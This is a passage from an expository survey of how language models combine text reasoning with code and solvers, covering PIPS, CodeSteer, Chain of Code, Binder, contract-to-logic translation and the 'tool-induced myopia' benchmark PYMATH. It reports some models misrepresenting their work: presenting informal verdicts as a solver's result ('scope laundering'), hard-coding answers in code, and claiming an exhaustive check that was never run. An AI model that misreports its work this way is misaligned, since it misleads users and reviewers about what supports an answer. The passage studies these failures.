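| GPT-4.1 mini | Ordinary | 36.1 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| o4-mini | Harmonic | 30.4 | 34.0 | 39.7 |
| o4-mini | Ordinary | 48.6 | 48.1 | 53.3 |

The abstract reports that PIPS gains 8.6 points over PoT. This is the harmonic-mean figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the gain for GPT-4.1 mini is only 0.8 points. With ordinary means, PIPS leads PoT by 1 to 5 points. At least a third of the 8.6 points comes from one task, Temporal Sequence, where Gemini's accuracy rose from 0.6% to 9.4%, a small improvement that has a large effect on the harmonic mean.

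PIPS's lead came from tasks that suit a program. On the other tasks, its harmonic mean was slightly below chain-of-thought's for Gemini (18.4% against 19.9%) and GPT-4.1 mini, and slightly above it for o4-mini. When Stein and colleagues made Gemini always write a real program for these tasks, it scored 15.1%, also lower than PoT with its trivial programs (16.6%).

PIPS sometimes chooses the wrong method. Exactly one of the two methods gave the right answer on 24.8% of the questions. With Gemini, PIPS chose that method on 65.3% of these, compared with 50% for a coin flip. On the rest, about 8.6% of all questions, it chose the method that gave the wrong answer.

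Removing parts of PIPS one after another shows that, as with XoT, deciding in advance how to solve a problem helped least. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the harmonic mean was 20.8% for the full method, 18.3% without this choice, 12.9% without the revision rounds as well, and 4.3% when the model also skipped writing down the data first. The paper's text gives somewhat smaller gains for the choice and the data step than these figures imply, but better programs clearly helped more than choosing between methods.

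A program can compute its answer and still be wrong. On Time Arithmetic, 98.8% of the programs that GPT-4.1 mini wrote with PIPS computed their answers, but its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 70.6% with PoT. The corrected program for the question about the cyan object also looks doubtful. It counts large objects whose x-coordinate lies between those of the brown ball (0.5) and the cyan object (0.7). Only a yellow cube at 0.6 qualifies, so the program returns 1, the right answer. But x seems to be the position from left to right, and the question asks about front and back. The first program's comments had also placed the blue sphere in the overlap, not the yellow cube. The evaluator could not detect the apparent mistake because the program ran, used its input and returned a sensible number.

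PIPS costs about $0.0023 per question with Gemini, compared with $0.0007 for chain-of-thought.

A system can also switch between text and code after it has produced an answer. *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to guide the much larger GPT-4o. In each of up to five rounds, the small model either accepts GPT-4o's latest answer as final or prompts GPT-4o to use text, use code or improve its code. Two checkers help it decide. One has GPT-4o write and run code to test its own answer. The other is a script that looks for loops, searches and similar operations in GPT-4o's code, because GPT-4o often wrote code that merely hard-coded an answer.

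Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o play both roles, kept the exchanges that ended in a correct answer, and fine-tuned the small model on them. They then trained it to prefer the better of two pieces of guidance. A correct final answer in round i scored 15 − i and a wrong one scored −i, so a correct answer in fewer rounds scored higher.

The system was tested on the 37 tasks of SymBench. A method's score on each task is its success rate as a percentage of the best success rate any method reached on that task, so a score of 100 can mean a 29% success rate on a very hard task. The table shows the average scores for GPT-4o.

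| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text only | 52.1 |
| Question alone, no instruction | 53.3 |
| Code only | 69.6 |
| OpenAI's Code Interpreter | 70.5 |
| Text or code, chosen once by a trained model | 77.9 |
| CodeSteer | 86.4 |

Choosing whether to write code helped more in CodeSteer than in PIPS. Using a model trained to make this choice once beat always writing code by 8.3 points, and having it continue to guide GPT-4o added another 8.5. On nine tasks that were not in the training data, CodeSteer scored 81.3, compared with 34.5 for GPT-4o given only the question.

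SymBench is a favorable test because every task has exact rules and most benefit from some kind of program. On Date Understanding, which depends more on reading, GPT-4o solved 90% of the problems with no guidance, 72% when told to write code and 87% with CodeSteer. CodeSteer recovered most of the loss from forced code but did not improve on the unguided model.

### Programs that call a language model

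Neither system can split a question. Stein and colleagues list this as a limitation of PIPS, which handles problems poorly if they need text for one part and a program for another. The fruit question is exactly such a problem, since the judging suits a language model and the counting suits Python. In Chain of Code, a model may therefore write a program that calls a function nobody has defined:

```
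objects = {"orange": 1, "violin": 1, "peaches": 2,
           "apple": 1, "pepper": 1, "plums": 3}
fruits = 0
for item in objects:
    if is_fruit(item):
        fruits += objects[item]
answer = fruits
```

Ordinary Python would stop with an error at a call to an undefined function such as `is_fruit`. Chain of Code runs the program line by line, and when a line fails, it gives the language model that line, the question, the earlier lines and the current values of the variables. The model writes what the values should be after that line, and Python continues from there.

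| Item | Model's judgement | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | Fruit | 1 |
| Violin | Not a fruit | 1 |
| Peaches | Fruit | 3 |
| Apple | Fruit | 4 |
| Pepper | Not a fruit | 4 |
| Plums | Fruit | 7 |

The model still decides about the pepper, but now in a separate step that a person can inspect. Python runs the loop and computes the total.

Li and colleagues tested Chain of Code on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard with text-davinci-003. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 72% for chain-of-thought and 68% for the average human rater. When only Python could run the programs, accuracy fell to 48%, because code for tasks such as detecting sarcasm usually failed. When the language model simulated every line, accuracy was 63%.

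Most of Chain of Code's lead over chain-of-thought came from tasks that suit an algorithm. On tasks that mainly require understanding language, the two did about equally well. Switching between Python and the model within a program also mattered less than the design suggests. A simpler version ran the whole program in Python and, if that failed, had the model simulate all of it. This reached 82%, so few of the tasks needed both in the same program.

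The method also depends on good examples. Chain of Code led chain-of-thought by 12 points with solved examples from the same task, but by only 6 (61% against 55%) with examples from other tasks. In that second setting, both methods scored 47% with a version of Google's PaLM 2.

**Binder.** A year earlier, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages*, had applied the same idea to tables. Their system, Binder, is one of the prompting methods that Hu and colleagues group with PAL and PoT. It extends SQL, the standard language for database queries, with calls to a language model. Suppose a table lists shirts with their country of manufacture, and the question asks for the best-selling shirt that comes from North America and contains no chemicals. The query looks roughly like this:

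```
SELECT shirt FROM t
WHERE f("North America?"; made_in) = 'yes'
  AND f("No chemicals?"; shirt) = 'yes'
ORDER BY sales DESC LIMIT 1
```

The table gives countries but not continents, so ordinary SQL can't answer the question. Each call to `f` sends a column to the language model, which returns a new column of yes-or-no answers. SQL then filters and sorts the rows. Codex wrote the queries and answered the calls.

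On the test set of WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables, Binder scored 64.6%, plain SQL 61.1% and Codex answering directly 48.7%. Cheng and colleagues also split the separate development questions by whether earlier researchers had managed to write an SQL query for them.

| Method | SQL can't express | SQL can express | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 40.3 | 53.4 | 50.5 |
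| SQL | 31.2 | 68.4 | 60.2 |
| Binder | 41.3 | 71.8 | 65.0 |

On the questions that SQL can't express, Binder beat SQL by 10.1 points but beat answering directly by only 1.0. Its practical advantage is that it does about as well as the better of the two methods on each kind of question, without having to choose between them.

Plain SQL scored 31.2% on questions it can't express, but many of its correct answers were accidental. In a sample of 100 questions from this group that both methods answered correctly, 33% of the SQL queries and 12% of Binder's were right by accident. If the same rates held for all the correct answers in the group, SQL would have answered only about 21% of the questions with sound queries, and Binder about 36%.

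Binder still has to identify which parts of a question need the language model. In a sample of 100 wrong answers, Codex had left out a necessary call to the model in 32. Other queries made the right calls but failed elsewhere. For a question about when Kansas State first won by at least ten points, Binder's query correctly used the model to extract the points from cells that combine each team's name with its score. It then searched for cells containing exactly "kansas state", found none because of the scores, and returned nothing.

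**Recursive language models.** When Binder writes a query, Codex sees only the first three rows of the table, so the table can be far longer than the model can read at once. *Recursive Language Models* by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) applies a similar approach to long texts of any kind. The text is stored as a variable in a Python session. The model writes code to search it and split it into pieces, calls a language model on the pieces, and combines the results. The paper reports that this works on inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the model's context window.

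Code can combine a model's judgements exactly, but it can't improve them. Errors of judgement accumulate, as the arithmetic errors did with the 51 receipts. If a program calls the model to judge whether each of 100 customer reviews is sarcastic, some answers will almost certainly be wrong, although the count of sarcastic reviews may still be close to correct because missed sarcasm and false alarms partly cancel out.

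### Translating contracts into logic

Law combines judgement and strict rules in nearly every sentence, which makes it a hard test of how to divide work between a model and a program. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate passages from confidentiality agreements into formal logic. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, then did the reasoning.

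Each question gives a passage P from a contract and a claim H. The claim follows from the passage if "P and not H" is impossible, and contradicts it if "P and H" is impossible. Otherwise the answer is neutral. One passage allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the claim is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. The passage doesn't establish that, so the answer is neutral, though a lawyer might accept the claim.

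Wang and colleagues relabeled these contracts by the strict definition because the existing labels reflected how lawyers read them. This changed 71 labels from "follows" to "neutral". Two annotators still disagreed on 19% of the cases, mostly about whether a claim followed or needed an unstated assumption. Deciding which assumptions are allowed is thus hard for people as well as models.

The table gives accuracy in percent for three methods. In the first, the model answered directly from the text. In the second, it translated the text into logic, then answered from that translation when prompted for the solver's result. In the third, Z3 ran the translation. The last column shows how often the solver code was still unusable after three rounds of repair. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%.

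| Model | Direct answer | Model reads the logic | Z3 runs the logic | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Only Claude did better by running the solver than by answering directly. The other four models lost more from errors in the translation than they gained from exact logic.

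According to the paper's discussion, Claude's code had errors in about 25.5% of cases, mainly mismatched types. The appendix, however, defines the same 25.5% as the share of wrong final answers, with the other 74.5% correct. All of Claude's code was usable after repair, so the figure covers more than faulty code and includes programs that ran without errors but encoded the contract wrongly.

A model translating a text into logic can add axioms that the text does not contain. In one example, a contract passage requires either party to return all materials on request within a certain number of days, and the claim to be checked is that the recipient may keep some information even after returning or destroying it. The model added rules about permissions, return obligations and duties that outlast the agreement, none of which appear in the passage. A solver treats every axiom as a fact, so its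 conclusion can be logically valid without following from the contract. The prompt may have encouraged these additions, because it told the models to write out the assumptions usual in contracts. Without any such assumptions, though, the solver would have answered "neutral" to claims that most lawyers would accept.

An invented axiom is harder to spot than the pepper in the fruit question because it looks as rigorous as the formulas around it. The solver also raises no error unless the axioms contradict each other.

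In the second method, models often reached a firm verdict by informal reasoning and presented it as the solver's result, when running the code gave "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. It occurred in 15.3% of cases for gpt-oss-120b and 52.5% for Qwen2.5 (28.6% after excluding invalid inputs). The opposite mistake, in which the solver found a correct firm answer and the model missed it, was much rarer, at 0.7% to 4.4%.

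Some of these unsupported verdicts were probably right. Claude scored 8.5 points higher when it read the logic itself than when Z3 ran it, perhaps because it could use the contract's wording to fill gaps in its translation. A lawyer would still be misled about where the answer came from. If a model claims that a solver confirmed a conclusion, the only safe check is to look for the solver's actual output.

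Wang and colleagues suggest leaving the disputed assumptions to a person. When the solver returns "neutral", it could search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict and show them to a lawyer. In the permitted-use example, the lawyer would only need to check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

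## Tool-induced myopia: correct answers with weaker reasoning

A model with an interpreter can reach a correct answer without showing why it is correct. In the AIME problem about bases, a loop that tries every base below 1,000 prints 21 and 49, but ruling out larger bases requires showing that b + 7 must divide 56. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) introduced the term "tool-induced myopia" for a model limiting its reasoning to what a tool can compute. The model searches numerically or checks cases instead of giving the argument the problem calls for, and it often still answers correctly. Running code for an exact calculation inside a complete derivation does not count as myopia.

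### A search without a proof

One of their examples is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two numbers, plus the product of another two, equals the product of the remaining two. Gemini 2.5 Flash began with algebra. It assumed that the sum equals the product of the two largest numbers and found that 6 to 11 works, because 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then wrote a script that tried every pairing for each starting number up to a limit. The script found two more sets, 1 to 6 (1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5) and 2 to 7 (2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 7). The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave the three sets as its answer.

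The answer is correct, but the script cannot rule out a set beyond its limit. A short argument can. The sum on the left is smallest when it uses the four smallest numbers and pairs the lowest of them with the highest, so it is at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). The product on the right is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). The two sides can be equal only if

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20

which simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. There are 15 ways to pair the numbers and three choices for the product on the right, which leaves 45 equations for each n and 270 in all. Python can check those completely, and the script then becomes part of a proof. Gemini had come close to this argument. It solved n² − 3n − 18 = 0 to get n = 6, but did not use the same expression to limit n.

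Another problem asks how many squares of a 7 × 7 board a "lame king" can visit without repeating one, if it starts in a corner and moves like a king but never within its column. The answer is 43. A program can find a path of 43 squares, but it would have to rule out every alternative to show that no path is longer. o4-mini wrote that a "sharper" counting argument gives 43 but did not carry it out. The argument is short. Every move changes the column by one, so the king alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns have 21 squares, so a path that starts in an odd column can visit at most 22 squares in odd columns, for a total of 43.

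### PYMATH and its four measures

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built a benchmark, PYMATH, from contest problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. They had GPT-5 sort 3,472 problems from four sources and kept the 1,679 that fit this description, 86% of them from Omni-MATH. They used 1,000 for testing and the rest for training. Two of the researchers labeled 40 problems by hand, and both agreed with 76% of GPT-5's "helpful but not sufficient" labels, so perhaps a quarter of the benchmark does not quite fit.

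They tested each model with and without its interpreter and compared the two versions on four measures. The first is the share of correct final answers. The second is the miss rate, the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks. A solution that lacks two of five reference steps has a miss rate of 40%. For the third, a pairwise preference, GPT-5 scores both versions' solutions from 0 to 5 for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra, and the solution with the lower average wins. The fourth is how often a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, which scores individual steps, accepts a solution. The last three measures are meant to assess the model's reasoning, so they cover only problems with a correct final answer.

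The table gives all four as percentages and lists the score without the interpreter first. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the solution written with the interpreter.

| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | Accepted by step scorer | Preferred with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 | 45.6 |
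| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 | 58.6 |

Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. Most of the gain came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, and the other five models gained only 1.3 points on average. The miss rate rose for every model, though by less than 3 points on average. The step scorer accepted fewer solutions from six of the seven models.

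The abstract reports that models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often" in the pairwise comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini's solutions won 58.6% of comparisons when written without the interpreter and 41.4% when written with it. The first rate is 41.5% higher than the second in relative terms, but the gap is 17.2 percentage points. *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, a post by the researchers' employer, Megagon Labs, is easier to misread because it states that models without tools outperform the others "by up to 41.5%".

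The same column contains evidence against a simple trade-off between accuracy and reasoning quality. GPT-5 preferred the solutions written with the interpreter for Claude Opus 4 (58.6%) and, narrowly, for o4-mini (50.9%). Accuracy improved most for these two models, so they should have done worst in the comparisons if the interpreter raised accuracy by weakening the reasoning. However, the step scorer accepted 20 percentage points fewer of Claude's solutions written with the interpreter, so the two measures conflict for the model that relied on code most.

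### How much the measures can show

GPT-4.1-mini has the largest gap in favor of text, yet it ran code on only 16.4% of the problems. If GPT-5 had split the other 83.6% evenly, the version with the interpreter would have won 41.8% of comparisons even if it lost every time it ran code. It actually won 41.4%. Unless the model used code much more often on the problems it solved, something besides running code must have contributed to the gap.

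Chance could explain part of it. If only pairs with two correct answers were compared, GPT-4.1-mini had at most 287 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. On that assumption, the preferences for GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash could all be ties.

Another possible cause is that offering a tool changes the prompt and the way the model responds. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GSM8K questions with irrelevant but related details added. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7% with chain-of-thought and 76.6% with a calculator. Putting the prompt in the format for calling tools lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, and having the model call a dummy tool that returned nothing useful lowered it by another 37.9. Replacing the dummy tool with a working calculator recovered only 27.8 points. Empty replies may do more harm than the calling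 procedure itself, so 37.9 points is probably too high an estimate of the procedure's effect, but the net loss of 14.1 points doesn't depend on that estimate. School word problems with a calculator are also very different from PYMATH.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that, for most models, the gap in favor of text grew with the number of tool calls in a solution. This could be because harder problems lead to both more calls and worse solutions, although comparing two solutions to the same problem controls for some of this. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models call tools about as often on simple problems as on complex ones, but models in that study averaged only about one call, whereas some PYMATH solutions had twelve or more.

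Restricting the measures to correct answers may matter more. Without an interpreter, a model usually needs a reasonably sound argument to get a hard problem right, but with one it can also succeed by search. The restriction therefore filters out weak reasoning more strictly in the text solutions. If the researchers scored each version on its own correct answers, o4-mini's miss rate with code also includes about 190 more problems than its rate without, and the added problems are probably harder. A cleaner test would give the same model the same problem with different limits on the number of interpreter calls.

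GPT-5 selected the problems, counted the missing steps and compared the solutions, so its biases could affect nearly every result. A bias toward OpenAI's style would mostly cancel out, since both solutions in a comparison come from the same model, but a bias against visible code would not. AI judges can agree closely when the grading task is clear. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models grade the same responses, and the scores of ten of the eleven models tested varied by less than 2.5 points between graders.

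They agree less about whether a solution takes a shortcut. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) had three models look for shortcuts in the same 300 solutions. GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each flagged about 26%.

The miss rate depends on the reference solution, so a valid proof by another route counts as missing steps. This probably explains much of the 46% that models missed even without tools. The step scorer accepted 93.0% of GPT-4.1-mini's correct solutions but only 57.5% of GPT-5's, which suggests that it handles long, self-correcting reasoning badly. It also looks for faulty steps, which a numerical search may not contain. When Ren and colleagues used a similar step checker to find shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one, and it also flagged 53% of the solutions without shortcuts.

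### What kinds of errors appear

GPT-5 also classified the errors in solutions where both versions had the right answer. With an interpreter, logic errors became more common in all seven models, by 3.1 points on average, and unsupported assumptions in six, by 3.4 points. Algebra and arithmetic errors fell by 2.4 points on average, as expected when Python does the calculating, although they rose in three models. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues list invalid strategies among the errors that increased, but their figures show a rise in only four models and a fall of 9.0 points for Claude Opus 4, so these errors became slightly less common on average.

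The miss rate did not correlate significantly with the complexity of the code, measured by either the number of lines or the number of branches, which Bi and colleagues used in their complexity score.

The researchers then read some of the solutions themselves. They first selected "high-risk" solutions, in which the answer was correct, GPT-5 preferred the text version and the step scorer flagged errors. Among the ten of these with the highest miss rates for each model, they found myopia in 38 of 70 (54.3%). Because these were the most suspicious solutions, the rate does not estimate how common myopia is overall, but it confirms that the measures together can find real cases. Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini had more cases than the Gemini models.

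Weaker models often used phrases such as "one numerically finds" when they replaced a derivation with a program's result. GPT-5 tended to make the same substitution without comment, which makes the missing derivation harder to notice.

### The same shortcuts without an interpreter

The audit did not cover solutions written without tools, so it cannot show how many of these shortcuts the interpreter caused. Ren and colleagues provide some evidence. They gave eleven models problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with a prompt that asked only for a step-by-step solution, then had AI judges look for shortcuts such as guessing, searching or extending a pattern from a few cases. The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam. Among correct answers to the two harder groups, the flagged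 share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

These figures are probably underestimates. When Ren and colleagues checked their judges against doctoral-level experts' labels on 300 solutions, the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. In mathematics, the most common shortcut was stating a formula from memory or guesswork (44%). Numerical search, enumeration and extended patterns together made up about a quarter. An interpreter makes searching much easier, so it may change which shortcuts a model takes as well as how often it takes them.

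Their definition covers more than missing proofs, however. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of six primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer correct. The model therefore justified its result, unlike Gemini in its search for sets of six integers.

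In some model families, newer versions take fewer shortcuts. On the same problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, before rising to 35.2% for Opus 4.8. None of the seven models in the PYMATH study is newer than GPT-5, so its results may not hold for newer models. Megagon Labs' public code repository, *TIM*, contains the 1,000 test problems and the judging software, so other groups can repeat the comparison with newer models or a different judge.

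### Two remedies

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two ways to reduce myopia in GPT-4.1. The first adds one sentence after each problem, written as if the model had said it, telling it to treat code and its output "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. The second fine-tunes the model with direct preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of solutions to make the better one more probable and the worse one less probable. GPT-4.1 wrote the better solutions with the added sentence, then made the worse ones by rewriting passages to skip steps and rely on the program's output. Both solutions in a pair had the same correct answer.

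| Version of GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Miss rate | Accepted by step scorer | Preferred over no interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 24.6 | 48.1 | 88.6 | – |
| Interpreter | 27.0 | 49.9 | 85.9 | 45.6 |
| Interpreter, added sentence | 25.1 | 49.4 | 82.9 | 52.7 |
| Interpreter, fine-tuned | 27.6 | 46.6 | 83.3 | 58.2 |

The judge preferred the answers produced with the added sentence, but accuracy fell by 1.9 points, which erased most of the gain from the interpreter. Fine-tuning improved the judge's preference by 12.6 points and lowered the miss rate by 3.3 points without reducing accuracy. Its accuracy was 0.6 points higher than the ordinary interpreter version's, a difference of six problems in 1,000 that could easily be chance. Both remedies received lower step scores than the untreated model.

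The fine-tuning may also have changed the model's wording. The prompt for the worse solutions suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", so the model could have learned to avoid these phrases as well as the habit behind them. A GPT-5 judge might reward either change, and a second human audit of the fine-tuned model would help distinguish them.

Ren and colleagues obtained a similar result with instructions alone. On mathematics, forbidding a list of shortcuts cut the share of flagged solutions from 32.4% to 14.6% and lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 48.5%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts rose only from 41.8% to 42.9%, because the models mostly declined to answer where they had previously guessed. Accuracy therefore became a better measure of the models' ability to derive answers, which improved little.

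Training can also reduce the number of calls. *AdaTIR* (2026) taught a model to use tools less on easier steps, which cut its average from 2.02 calls to 1.45 and raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 33.8% to 37.1%. The trained model still led by 4.8 points when it could not call tools. This suggests that it depends less on the tool, but we cannot tell from accuracy whether its written arguments improved.

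### When the argument matters

For many uses, only the number matters. A percentage change in a company's revenue needs no proof, and a short program for it contains the derivation. With its interpreter, o4-mini solves 193 more of the 1,000 contest problems, so the interpreter is the better choice when the goal is as many correct answers as possible. Training that rewards only the final answer, as ReTool's does, also pushes models toward that goal.

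A proof has to cover every case, because a pattern that holds for many cases can still fail. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The grading rubric in *BrokenMath* (2025) therefore severely penalizes solutions that generalize from a pattern without proving it, and a prompt in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) forbids claiming a result for all N after checking N = 1 to 3. Designers of short-answer tests can only make guessing harder, for example by rewriting olympiad problems to avoid yes-or-no answers, as *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes.

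Weaker reasoning also makes an answer less useful for teaching. If a student asks why there are only three sets of six integers, a script that finds three gives the right answer but doesn't explain why there are no others. The bound on n would help the student with the next problem.

A reviewer auditing code can rerun the script and see which values it covered, but still has to notice that the claim "there are no others" goes beyond them. Text can be harder to audit because the model may report a check it never ran. In one solution that Ren and colleagues' experts examined, a model said an exhaustive check had shown that a number was prime. It had made up the check, and the number was 23² × 1867. A few lines of Python would have found the factor 23.
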